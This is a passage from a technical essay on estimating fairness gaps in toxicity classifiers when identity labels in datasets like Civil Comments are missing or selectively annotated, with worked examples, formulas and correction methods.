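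AEG = ½ − U / (n₁n₀).

The result ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. At 0.5 every comment in the group outscores every comment in the complement, and at −0.5 the reverse is true. (Borkan and colleagues describe these extremes the other way round in one sentence, but their probability formula and their examples follow the convention used here.)

In a small example, three harmless comments from the group score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and three from the complement score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The complement's comment scores higher in two of the nine pairs, so the Negative AEG is ½ − 2/9, or about 0.28. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags none of the six comments, so the false positive rates are equal. At 0.55, it flags two of the three group comments and none of the others. A site that tested only its threshold of 0.8 would find no gap, but one might appear if it later lowered the threshold.

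Borkan and colleagues simulate a milder version of this bias, in which all scores in a group are slightly too high. A threshold can still separate toxic from non-toxic comments perfectly. At that threshold the equalized odds gap is zero, but the AEG is 0.42 in both toxicity classes.

They found a similar pattern in Perspective API when they compared an early version with a later one that Jigsaw had trained to reduce bias. Their test used 77,000 artificial sentences built around 50 identity terms. In the early version, a toxic sentence without the word "homosexual" had a 43% chance of scoring higher than a harmless sentence with it. In the later version, the chance was 91%, but the Negative AEG for the word fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. Harmless sentences with the word now usually scored lower than toxic ones, but they still scored higher than most other harmless sentences.

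Borkan and colleagues found that, among real comments, harmless ones that mention an identity tended to score higher than other harmless ones (a Negative AEG above zero), and toxic ones that mention an identity tended to score lower than other toxic ones (a Positive AEG below zero). At a suitable threshold, this would produce both more false positives and more false negatives for the same group.

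The AEG compares a group with its complement. If an analyst draws the second comment from the whole toxicity class instead, the result is again scaled by 1 − π. With probability π, the second comment comes from the group itself, and either comment is equally likely to score higher, so only the remaining draws can contribute to the gap. An analyst without reliable labels for the complement can therefore use all comments in the class here too, but the measured gap again shrinks more for larger groups.

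Borkan and colleagues prove that an AEG of zero guarantees equal rates at some threshold between 0 and 1, but not at every threshold. For example, suppose a group has two comments that score 0.1 and 0.9, and its complement has two that both score 0.3. The complement's comment scores higher in half of the pairs, so the AEG is zero, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags half of the group and none of the complement. The mean scores also differ, at 0.5 for the group and 0.3 for the complement. This contradicts Borkan's remark that an AEG of zero implies identical means, and it shows that the AEG and generalized equalized odds can disagree.

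A large AEG can also have no practical effect, because the measure depends only on which comment scores higher, not on the size of the difference. If all harmless comments in the group scored 0.02 and all other harmless comments scored 0.01, the Negative AEG would be 0.5, its maximum, but no sensible threshold would flag any of them. The AEG is most useful for a classifier that many sites share, each with its own threshold. A site that has chosen one threshold still needs the true and false positive rates at that threshold, because they measure the shares of toxic and harmless comments it blocks.

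## Why missing identity labels can leave the estimate sound

In one paragraph of their appendix, Baldini and colleagues give the many missing identity labels in Civil Comments as a reason for choosing equalized odds. Their argument is correct for the group-to-overall gap, but only under a condition, not stated there, on how annotators chose the labelled comments.

### From the argument to a procedure

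To avoid relying on the recorded complement, Baldini and colleagues measure the violation in each toxicity class as m₁ − m.

The group rate m₁ is an average over comments that mention religion, so an analyst can estimate it from the comments labelled as mentioning religion. The overall rate m requires no identity labels, so a comment with blank identity fields counts towards m but not towards m₁. Baldini and colleagues conclude that missing annotations do not affect the estimate, as long as annotators labelled a "sufficient number" of comments.

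As a procedure, the estimate looks like this:

1. Run the classifier on every comment in the test set and apply the threshold.
2. Separate the toxic comments from the non-toxic ones.
3. Calculate the share of all toxic comments that the classifier flags. This is m.
4. Calculate the same share for the toxic comments with a positive label for the identity. This estimates m₁.
5. Subtract m from the estimate of m₁.
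6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the non-toxic comments, and report the larger of the two absolute differences.

In the earlier example of 1,000 non-toxic comments, the classifier flags 60 of the 200 that mention religion and 80 of the other 800. Suppose annotators checked a random quarter of the 200, and the classifier flags 15 of these 50. The estimate of m₁ is 15/50 = 0.30, and m is 140/1,000 = 0.14. The estimated gap is 0.16, the same as with all 200 labels.

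Step 3 has to use all the comments in the class, including those that nobody checked for identities. Suppose annotators checked half of the religious comments but only a tenth of the others. They would have checked 100 religious comments, of which 30 were flagged, and 80 others, of which 8 were flagged. The flag rate among the checked comments is 38/180, or 0.21, which is higher than the 0.14 for the whole class because religious comments are over-represented. An analyst who used the higher rate would report a gap of 0.09 instead of 0.16.

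### The condition that the argument leaves out

Let R be 1 if annotators checked a comment for identities and 0 if they did not. (The previous section used R for the classifier's score.) Assume for now that annotators correctly label every comment they check, so that a positive label means A = 1 and R = 1.

With more and more labelled comments, the share that the classifier flags among them converges to

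P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y, R = 1).

The rate that the analyst wants is m₁ = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), which covers the group's unchecked comments too. The two are equal if R is independent of Ŷ given A = 1 and Y = y. In that case the estimate converges to

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y, R = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) = m₁ − m,

which is the true group-to-overall gap.

For the estimate to be sound, annotators must have checked the same proportion of the group's flagged comments as of its unflagged ones. This must hold separately for toxic and non-toxic comments. In the example, they checked a quarter of each, 15 of the 60 flagged comments and 35 of the 140 unflagged ones. If they had checked half of the flagged ones, the estimate of m₁ would have been 30/65, or 0.46.

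A "sufficient number" of labels does not replace this condition. More labels reduce random error, but the estimate stays biased if annotators label flagged comments more often. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) derives the same condition for data such as loan records, which include only the applicants who got a loan. A group's error rates in such data match its true error rates only if the classifier's prediction is independent of past loan decisions, given the true outcome and the group. The condition usually fails in lending because the past decisions and the new classifier both depend on the applicants' features, and collecting more of the same data does not correct the estimate.

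The loan data omit rejected applicants altogether, so an analyst cannot calculate even the overall error rates. Civil Comments is missing only identity labels, so the missing data do not affect m. But Goel and colleagues' reasoning applies to m₁. A toxicity classifier bases its decision on a comment's text. If selection for annotation also depended on the text, as Jigsaw's preselection did, R and Ŷ may be related.

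### What the condition permits

The condition is weaker than requiring annotators to check a random sample of all comments. They may check comments that mention religion far more often than others. Medical statisticians have a general version of this result for analyses that drop incomplete records. Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) note in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* that such an analysis remains valid when a variable's chance of being missing depends on its own value, as long as it does not also depend on the outcome. Here the outcome is the classifier's decision, and the variable with missing values is A. So seeking out comments with identity content, as Jigsaw did, does not by itself bias m₁.

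The estimate also stays correct if annotators check toxic comments more often than non-toxic ones, because the procedure handles the two classes separately. It can stay correct even if annotators favour some kinds of text within a class. For example, they can check long comments more often than short ones, as long as the classifier flags long and short comments about religion at the same rate within each class.

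Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for data in which some members of a category have labels but no non-members do. Most of these methods assume that annotators selected members "completely at random", so every member had the same chance of getting a label. This assumption guarantees the condition for m₁, but the condition can also hold without it.

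Whether the condition holds depends on the annotators, the classifier and its threshold. The preference for long comments could be harmless for one classifier but bias the estimate for another that flags long comments more readily. An analyst who compares several classifiers on the same labels, as Baldini and colleagues did with more than a dozen, needs the condition to hold for each one.

This assumption is hard to test, because the analyst does not know which unchecked comments belong to the group. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015) recommend examining whether missingness is related to the fully observed variables. For toxicity data, this means testing whether the classifier flags checked comments more often than unchecked ones of the same toxicity.

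The result can mislead. In the earlier example, annotators checked half of the religious comments and a tenth of the others, choosing at random within each set. The condition holds, yet the classifier flags 21% of the checked comments and only 12% of the unchecked ones (102 of 820), because religious comments are more common among the checked comments and the classifier flags them more often. Bartlett and colleagues also warn that opposing effects can cancel out, so finding no difference would not prove that the condition holds. A documented selection procedure is therefore better evidence than the test.

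### Using the recorded complement instead

Many analysts compare the comments labelled as belonging to a group with all the other comments, which treats every unlabelled comment as outside the group. Bekker and Davis call this the most naive assumption. But if annotators labelled a random part of the group, the resulting error is limited and easy to calculate.

Within one toxicity class, let π be the group share and q the fraction of the group's comments that have a positive label. As fractions of the class, the recorded complement contains the true complement, 1 − π, and the unlabelled group comments, π(1 − q). Together they make up 1 − πq. The rate in the recorded complement is therefore

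m_rec = [(1 − π)m₀ + π(1 − q)m₁] / (1 − πq).

Subtracting this from m₁ and putting everything over the same denominator gives

m₁ − m_rec = [(1 − πq)m₁ − π(1 − q)m₁ − (1 − π)m₀] / (1 − πq).

The terms in m₁ add up to (1 − π)m₁, so

m₁ − m_rec = (1 − π) / (1 − πq) × (m₁ − m₀).

The measured gap is the true group-to-complement gap times a factor between 1 − π and 1. In the example, π = 0.2, q = 0.25 and the true gap is 0.20, so the factor is 0.8/0.95 = 0.842 and the measured gap is 0.168. Counting directly gives the same result. The recorded complement has 125 flags in 950 comments, a rate of 0.132, which is 0.168 below the group's rate of 0.30.

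The next table keeps π at 0.2 and the true gap at 0.20 and changes only the fraction of the group with labels:

| Labelled fraction q | Factor | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 75% | 0.941 | 0.188 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.178 |
| 25% | 0.842 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.808 | 0.162 |
| Near 0 | 0.800 | 0.160 |

At q = 1, the recorded complement is the true complement, and the measured gap is correct. As q approaches 0, nearly all the group's comments end up in the recorded complement, so it becomes almost the same as the whole class and the measured gap approaches the group-to-overall gap. Random missingness therefore cannot shrink the measured gap below the group-to-overall gap or change its sign.

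Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove a more general result for group labels that are wrong in both directions. Suppose a fraction α of the cases recorded as in the group do not belong to it, and a fraction β of the cases recorded as outside it do. The measured gap is then 1 − α − β times the true gap, assuming the misplaced cases are typical of the set they truly belong to. Missing labels are the special case with α = 0 and β = π(1 − q)/(1 − πq). In the example, β is 150/950, or 0.158, which again gives the factor of 0.842.

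Comparing the group with the recorded complement also gives the analyst the same information as comparing it with the whole class. The analyst can find πq, the fraction of the class that is labelled, by counting. Dividing the group-to-overall gap by 1 − πq then gives the gap to the recorded complement, which in the example is 0.16/0.95 ≈ 0.168. Neither gap gives the true group-to-complement gap unless the analyst also knows π.

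Baldini and colleagues report a gap of 0.18 for religion with BERT, which they evidently measured against the recorded complement. If annotation was random within the group, and the earlier range of 3.4% (the labelled share) to 15% holds in each toxicity class, the factor is between 0.88 and 1, and the true gap is between 0.18 and 0.20. Missing labels would then have made little difference to their result.

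Missing labels would matter more for a larger group. Race labels apply to 35.6% of the HateXplain test posts, and if three-quarters of them disappeared at random, the measured gap between the posts still labeled and all the others would be 29% too small. HateXplain would be a good dataset for testing the estimate, since an analyst could hide some of its labels and compare the result with the gap from the full set. Tomar (2025) ran a related experiment on census data in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, but hid group labels only from the methods for training and correcting classifiers. The evaluation used complete labels, so the results do not show how well an analyst can measure a gap when labels are missing.

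Civil Comments records which comments annotators checked, so an analyst can also compare the labelled group with comments that annotators found not to mention the identity. This estimates the group-to-complement gap without π. But it requires R to be independent of Ŷ in both the group and the complement, while the method in the appendix requires independence only in the group.

### Statistical parity has the same form

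The argument in the appendix also applies to statistical parity, which Agarwal and colleagues write as E[Ŷ | A = a] = E[Ŷ]. Like equalized odds, it compares a group's average with an overall average. Computing the overall flagging rate requires no identity labels, so if blank identity fields were the only concern, statistical parity would work just as well.

For statistical parity, R must be independent of Ŷ given only A = 1. Any useful classifier flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones, so annotators who prefer to label toxic comments will also tend to pick flagged ones. The group's flagging rate among labelled comments is then too high. Equalized odds avoids this problem because it compares comments of the same toxicity, so the mix of toxic and harmless comments in the sample does not matter.

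Suppose a group has 1,000 comments, 10% of them toxic, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Annotators check all 100 toxic comments but only a random 100 of the 900 harmless ones, so half of the annotated comments are toxic.

| | All group comments | Annotated group comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Non-toxic | 900 | 100 |
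| Non-toxic and flagged | 90 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 17% | 45% |
| Share classified correctly | 89% | 85% |
| Share of flagged comments that are toxic | 47% | 89% |

The error rates are the same in both columns, but the share flagged rises from 0.17 to 0.45. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the formula behind the change. If p is the toxic share of a group, then

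share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

The flagging rate is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 when p = 0.1, and 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 when p = 0.5. Each additional percentage point of toxicity raises the flagging rate by TPR − FPR, here 0.7 points.

An analyst could easily mistake this for unfairness. If all other comments were also 10% toxic and the classifier had the same error rates on them, it would satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. But the analyst would compare a flagging rate of 0.45 among labelled group comments with an overall rate of 0.17 and report a parity gap of 0.28.

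*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that equalized odds does not change when only the share of positive cases within each group changes. The paper is about changes such as a disease becoming more common among a hospital's patients after the hospital starts using a diagnostic model. The same algebra applies when the choice of which comments get identity labels depends only on toxicity, because that choice changes how many toxic comments are in the sample but not which kinds of toxic or harmless comments are in it.

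An analyst can easily correct statistical parity if they know what proportion of the group's comments annotators checked in each toxicity class. In the table, annotators checked one in nine harmless comments, so counting each checked one nine times restores the flagging rate to 0.17. If selection depended on toxicity alone, the analyst could take the proportions from the whole dataset. In Civil Comments, selection also favoured identity content, so the proportions for the whole dataset do not apply to a single group, and the group's own proportions are unknown.

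### Equal precision conditions on the decision

A third fairness measure, equal precision, requires the same share of flagged comments to be truly toxic in every group. This reverses the roles of Y and Ŷ in equalized odds, which compares decisions (Ŷ) among comments with the same true label (Y).

Agarwal and colleagues' training method cannot handle equal precision as a constraint, because the set of flagged comments changes as the classifier changes. An analyst can still check for equal precision in a finished classifier by comparing the precision among labelled group comments with the precision among all flagged comments. The overall figure again requires no identity labels.

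For this comparison, R must be independent of Y among the group's flagged comments. This condition fails if annotators prefer toxic comments, and in the table the group's precision then rises from 47% to 89%. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* explains that such a study can still show how often a test detects the disease and how often it correctly clears healthy people, but not directly how likely a person with a positive result is to be ill.

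Annotation that depends only on the classifier's decision has the opposite effect. Suppose moderators check identities only in flagged comments and label a random half of the group's 170. They get 40 toxic comments and 45 harmless ones, so precision is 47%, as it should be. But the sample contains no unflagged comments, and both error rates appear to be 100%. (In medicine, the related error of confirming a diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive is known as verification bias.)

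| Measure | What the labelled group comments must satisfy | Annotation depends only on toxicity | Annotation depends only on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | R independent of Ŷ, given Y | Correct | Biased |
| Statistical parity | R independent of Ŷ | Biased | Biased |
| Equal precision | R independent of Y among flagged comments | Biased | Correct |

For Civil Comments, the condition for equalized odds is the more plausible of the two. Jigsaw released the identity labels in 2019, before Baldini and colleagues trained their classifiers, so it cannot have used those classifiers' decisions to choose which comments to label. The choice of comments and the decisions could be related only through features of the text that affected both. By contrast, if a site asks its moderators to record identities while they review flagged comments, the labels can be used to compare precision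 but not error rates.

### The group share remains unknown

Even when the condition holds, an analyst cannot determine π, the share of comments that mention the identity, from positive labels and blanks alone. A comment may have no positive label because it does not mention the identity or because nobody checked it. Bekker and Davis explain that a small group with nearly complete labels can produce the same data as a large group with few labels. The analyst can measure only the product πq, which is the share of all comments that have a positive label.

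In the running example, the analyst knows that 50 of 1,000 harmless comments have a religion label, that the classifier flags 15 of these, and that it flags 140 comments overall. All three cases in this table fit those facts:

| Group share π | Labelled fraction q | Complement's rate m₀ | Group-to-complement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.132 | 0.168 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 40% | 12.5% | 0.033 | 0.267 |

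The group-to-overall gap is 0.16 in every row. Labelling more comments in the same way would make that figure more precise but would not show which row is correct.

The data still limit both π and the gap. The classifier flags 30% of the group, and those flags cannot exceed the 14% of all comments that it flags. So π is at most 0.14/0.30, or 47%, at which point the complement's rate is zero and the gap is 0.30. If the group contains only the 50 labelled comments, the gap is 0.168, so the true gap must lie between 0.168 and 0.30. Whenever the group's rate is above the overall rate, the gap to the recorded complement is the lower limit and m₁ is the upper limit. An analyst who finds a large gap can therefore report it without knowing π, but a small measured gap doesn't prove that the true gap is small.

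The most direct way to narrow the range is to draw a random sample from each toxicity class and check every comment for mentions of the identity. The share that mentions it estimates π, the only quantity still needed for the conversion to the group-to-complement gap. The 15% found among identity-rated Civil Comments cannot be used as this estimate because Jigsaw preselected comments for identity rating.

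If annotators checked a representative set of comments outside the group, the analyst can estimate m₀ from these and solve the weighted average for π:

π = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

In the example this is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. The formula is unstable when m₁ and m₀ are close and undefined when they are equal, although the gap is then zero for any π.

Bekker and Davis list assumptions that can replace some of this extra work. One is that some recognisable subset of the data belongs entirely to the group. For example, nearly all comments that contain the word "Muslims" mention religion, so the fraction of them with a religion label could be used to estimate q. Dividing the labelled share of the class by q would then give π. But models that search for identity content probably find "Muslims" more easily than an indirect reference to faith. The estimate of q would then be too high for the whole group,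 and the estimate of π too low.

Another approach is to train a second classifier that predicts A for the unchecked comments, as *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) proposes for cases where one dataset has group labels and another has true labels. This supplies the missing labels but introduces the second classifier's mistakes. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) shows that the resulting error depends on how these mistakes are distributed as well as how many there are. For instance, if the second classifier tends to miss religious comments that the toxicity classifier doesn't flag, the flagging rate among the comments it finds will be too high, and the analyst will overestimate m₁.

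## When the annotated comments are not typical of their group

Under selective annotation, annotators check different proportions of a group's flagged and unflagged comments, which biases the estimate of m₁, the group's true or false positive rate. This can happen even if the annotators never saw the classifier's decisions, or finished before anyone built the classifier.

### How selection and decision become related

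Some comments name a religion, for example with the word "Muslims". Others only allude to it, like the phrase "people who do not believe in any god" that Borkan and colleagues mention. A search for comments about religion will find the explicit ones more easily. Toxicity classifiers also tend to react to identity words, so they probably flag harmless comments that name a religion more often than those that allude to one. The comments that are easiest to find would then also be the ones the classifier is most likely to flag.

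In the following invented example, a group contains 1,000 harmless comments about religion:

| | Explicit mention | Indirect mention | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Annotated | 224 | 136 | 360 |
| Annotated and flagged | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| True false positive rate | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Rate among annotated comments | 50% | 6% | 33% |

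Annotators checked a random 70% of the explicit comments and a random 20% of the indirect ones. The rate for each kind is therefore correct, but the rate for the whole group is wrong because explicit comments make up 62% of the annotated sample and only 32% of the group.

Goel and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects, to work out what an analyst can recover from incomplete data. In a graph of this example, arrows run from the text to both the selection and the decision, so the selection and the decision are connected through the text. Looking only at harmless comments about religion does not remove this connection, because their wording still varies.

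In other settings, the decision can influence who gets a label. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes a system for monitoring hiring software with group labels that job applicants volunteer. Applicants are asked for their consent only after they know the outcome, so their answers cannot affect their chances, but the outcome may affect who answers. If rejected applicants were more willing to share their data, the rejection rate would be higher among labelled applicants than among all applicants. The paper warns about this kind of bias.

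### The size of the error

Within one toxicity class, let s₁ be the probability that annotators check a flagged comment from the group, and s₀ the probability that they check an unflagged one. A share m₁s₁ of the group is then both flagged and annotated, and a share (1 − m₁)s₀ is unflagged and annotated. The rate among the annotated comments is

r = m₁s₁ / [m₁s₁ + (1 − m₁)s₀].

Dividing r by 1 − r cancels the denominator and leaves a simpler relation between odds:

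r / (1 − r) = [m₁ / (1 − m₁)] × (s₁ / s₀).

The measured odds of a flag are the true odds times the ratio of the two annotation probabilities, s₁/s₀. In the example, annotators checked 120 of the 200 flagged comments (s₁ = 0.6) and 240 of the 800 unflagged ones (s₀ = 0.3), so the ratio is 2. The true odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and the measured odds are 0.50, which gives a flag rate of 0.33 instead of 0.20. If the classifier flags 12% of all harmless comments, the measured gap between the group's rate and the overall rate is 0.21, while the true gap is 0.08.

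The next table keeps the true rate at 0.20 and the overall rate at 0.12:

| s₁/s₀ | Measured rate | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Selective annotation can reverse the sign of a gap, which labels missing at random cannot do. In the first row, annotators check flagged comments half as often as unflagged ones, which makes a classifier that over-flags the group appear to treat it slightly better than average.

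The same ratio distorts rates in the middle of the range more than rates near 0 or 1. With s₁/s₀ = 1.5, a false positive rate of 5% appears as 7.3%, while a true positive rate of 70% appears as 78%. That 8-point error is nearly as large as the gaps of 0.10 that Baldini and colleagues report for race and gender with BERT.

A ratio above 1 raises both measured rates, so it exaggerates the over-flagging of harmless comments and can hide missed abuse. Suppose a classifier catches 65% of the toxic comments about a group and 70% of toxic comments overall. With a ratio of 1.5, the group's measured rate is 74%, so the group appears to be better protected than average when it is less protected.

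The error depends only on the ratio s₁/s₀, not on the number of annotated comments. In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) warn that errors from selection bias "do not vanish with increasing dataset sizes". Extra labels reduce the bias only if they bring s₁ and s₀ closer together, for instance when annotators run out of explicit comments and move on to the others.

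How the labels went missing can therefore matter more than how many are missing. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) hid 90% of the gender labels in a census dataset uniformly at random, and its method for training fair classifiers still performed well. The paper suggests this is because random deletion leaves the method's estimates unbiased. In the religion example, annotators missed only 64% of the group, but the measured gap is more than twice the true one.

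Labels can also be "missing not at random" without causing this error. In some of Tomar's experiments, people outside the largest combination of race and sex kept their labels only a quarter as often as people in it. But within each combination, deletion did not depend on the classifier's decisions, so s₁ and s₀ would be equal. We can therefore learn little about selective annotation from these experiments.

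### What this means for Civil Comments

Jigsaw's preselection of comments for identity rating may have caused this error, depending on how a comment's wording affected the outputs of the preselection models and of the toxicity classifier.

Perspective API gave high toxicity scores to harmless artificial sentences containing certain identity terms, and Borkan and colleagues found that the same identities had the worst results in real comments. But these tests compared sentences with different identity terms, so they don't show whether the classifier treats explicit and indirect mentions of the same identity differently.

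The preselection models probably detected plain identity words more easily than allusions. But they were trained on labels from human raters, who can recognise indirect mentions such as "same-sex marriage", so the models may have detected many of these too.

Most likely, s₁/s₀ is above 1 and the measured rates are too high. This is an inference, since Borkan and colleagues do not report how often raters checked flagged and unflagged comments. The measured rates could instead be too low if the models disproportionately selected calm discussions of church affairs, which a toxicity classifier seldom flags.

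Jigsaw preselected only some of the comments, which limits the error. Suppose half of the group's 360 annotated comments came from a random sample and the other half from preselection that still favoured flagged comments two to one. Then s₁ is 0.48, s₀ is 0.33, and the measured rate is 0.27 instead of 0.33.

An analyst can run a partial test with an identity word. Nearly all comments that contain "Muslims" belong to the religion group, whether or not anyone annotated them. Among the harmless ones, the analyst can compare how often flagged and unflagged comments were annotated. A clear difference would be a warning sign. Finding no difference would prove little, because the bias may come from annotating explicit and indirect mentions at different rates. In the invented example, annotators covered 70% of both the flagged and the unflagged explicit comments, so this test would find nothing wrong.

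### Dropping the unannotated comments

Dropping every comment without identity ratings causes a separate error. The analyst then computes the overall rate m from a set with too many identity mentions, as in the earlier example, where the gap shrank from 0.16 to 0.09.

The benchmark version of Civil Comments in *WILDS* leaves out about 1.5 million comments that have toxicity labels but no identity ratings. *WILDS* reports that a model with standard training has an average accuracy of 92.2% and an accuracy of 56.0% on the worst-performing group. The average covers only comments that raters checked for identities.

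In *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), about 14% of the 191,671 comments labelled with at least one of nine identities are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. That difference alone would not affect equalized odds, but the paper also found that false positive rates were highest for comments about gay, Muslim, Jewish and Black people. A baseline with more of these comments will have a higher false positive rate.

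To see how much this can matter, add 9,000 other harmless comments to the 1,000 about religion. Of these, 1,000 mention another identity, and the classifier flags 20% of them. The other 8,000 mention no identity, and it flags 10%. The overall rate is 1,200/10,000 = 0.12, as before. Annotators check 360 comments about religion, 360 about other identities and 400 of the rest. This table gives the measured group-to-overall gap for religion, which should be 0.08:

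| How annotators chose identity comments | Baseline: all comments | Baseline: annotated comments only |
|---|---|---|
| At random within each group | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 | 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 |
| Favouring flagged comments two to one | 0.33 − 0.12 = 0.21 | 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08 |

Dropping the unannotated comments cuts the gap by more than half, even when annotators choose comments at random within each group. This is partly because comments that mention religion now make up a third of the baseline instead of a tenth, and partly because another third mention other identities, and the classifier over-flags those comments just as much.

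The two errors happen to cancel almost exactly in the bottom right cell. An analyst might conclude from the plausible result that the method works, even though both rates are far too high. The errors would not cancel with a different classifier or a different mix of comments.

### Rating a random sample of the rest

The most reliable remedy is to have people rate a random sample of the unrated comments. The existing ratings are still usable, even if the original selection was biased, because the new sample represents all the comments that selection left out.

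In the example, 640 harmless comments about religion have no annotation, and the classifier flags 80 of them. Suppose annotators check a random tenth of all unannotated harmless comments. On average they will find 64 about religion, of which 8 are flagged. Each of these stands for ten comments, while each comment annotated earlier stands only for itself:

(120 + 10 × 8) / (360 + 10 × 64) = 200/1,000 = 0.20.

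This is the true rate. The denominator also gives the group's size, which the analyst needs for the conversion to the group-to-complement gap.

A Civil Comments test set has roughly 76,000 comments without identity ratings, so a random tenth would be about 7,600 comments. If the usual 8% are toxic, that sample would include only about 600 toxic comments, and few of them would concern any one group. The calculation treats toxic and harmless comments separately, so raters could instead check half of the toxic comments and a tenth of the harmless ones. The result is still unbiased as long as the analyst records these fractions and draws at random within each class.

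### Weighting the existing annotations

If the original selection probabilities are known, the existing annotations may be enough. Let s(x) be the probability that annotators checked a comment with text x. The analyst counts each annotated comment from the group 1/s(x) times:

estimate of m₁ = Σ Ŷ/s(x) ÷ Σ 1/s(x).

In the example, each explicit comment has a weight of 1/0.7 and each indirect one has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The 112 flagged explicit comments then represent 160, and the 8 flagged indirect ones represent 40. The weighted total is 200 flagged comments out of 1,000, so the estimate is again 0.20.

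Weighting the annotated comments requires knowing the probability that each was selected, and every comment in the group must have had some chance of selection. If the selection procedure never picked sarcastic allusions to religion, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

Jigsaw's published data do not include these probabilities, so an analyst would have to estimate them, for example by training a model to predict from a comment's text whether anyone rated it for identity. If selection depends only on recorded information, in this case the text, the labels are "missing at random" and weighting can remove the bias. But the model has to capture the features that affect selection, and the difference between naming a religion and implying one is hard to reduce to a few variables.

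Statisticians can reduce the dependence on such a model. *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random* (2026) combines estimated selection probabilities with a second model that predicts the missing variable. The combination is "doubly robust", meaning the estimate is still consistent if only one of the two models is right. For comments, the missing variable is the identity label. Many existing methods rely on predicted labels, according to the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), but these labels introduce their own errors.

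A comment with a 0.1% chance of selection counts a thousand times, so analysts often set a minimum probability to limit such large weights. *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random* (2026) compared minimums of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% on the same 500 simulated samples. The estimate that used the weights directly changed noticeably with the minimum, while two estimates based on predicted outcomes hardly changed. An analyst who weights comments directly should therefore report results for several minimums.

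### A correction for unknown selection

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues try to infer the weights without knowing how the selection worked. They assume "sub-class-conditional invariance", which means that each class is a mixture of several kinds of cases, and that selection changes how common each kind is but not the distribution of cases within it. The invented example satisfies this assumption because annotators over-sampled explicit comments but chose at random among them. Groups may also differ only in their proportions of each kind.

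The method needs a biased sample with true class labels, such as toxic and non-toxic, and a representative sample with group labels but no class labels. An algorithm models each kind of case as a bell-shaped cluster of features and estimates how common it is in each dataset. It then gives less weight in the error rates to kinds that are over-represented in the biased sample. One version of the method uses only the group's labelled cases. Another reweights all the labelled cases to resemble the group, so the biased sample does not need group labels.

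De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested both versions of the correction on artificial datasets of 25,000 cases each, with either half or a tenth of them labelled. Where selection was most biased, the uncorrected fairness measures were off by as much as 0.25 to 0.4 on average. With either correction, the error rose only slightly as selection became more biased. The version that uses only the group's own cases did less well when labels were scarce and the group made up just 5% of the labelled data, estimating true and false positive rates slightly less accurately than an older method that ignores selection bias.

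These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers generated the data from the kind of mixture it assumes and gave the algorithm the correct number of clusters. Their test on real data used MutPred2, a program that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The corrected true positive rates for variants found in Europeans and in other populations differed by at most 0.011, and the false positive rates by at most 0.005. But nobody knows the true differences, so this test cannot show whether the correction worked.

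The method also does not suit Civil Comments, because it requires a representative sample of comments with identity labels. Those comments would already have toxicity labels, so an analyst could calculate the group's error rates directly, without the correction.

### Bounds when the selection rule is unknown

An analyst without new ratings or credible weights can still work out which values of m₁ are possible. Economists call this approach partial identification, which *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) describes as deriving bounds when assumptions do not determine an exact value.

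Let ρ be the share of the group's comments in one toxicity class that annotators checked (the labelled fraction q of the previous section), and r the rate among them. The annotated flagged comments make up ρr of the group. The unannotated share, 1 − ρ, could be entirely unflagged or entirely flagged, so

ρr ≤ m₁ ≤ ρr + 1 − ρ.

In the example, ρ = 0.36 and r = 0.33, so the true rate is between 0.12 and 0.76. The overall rate is 0.12, so the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate could be anything from 0 to 0.64. The range is always 1 − ρ wide, however many comments the group has. Narrowing it to 0.10 would require annotating 90% of the group's comments.

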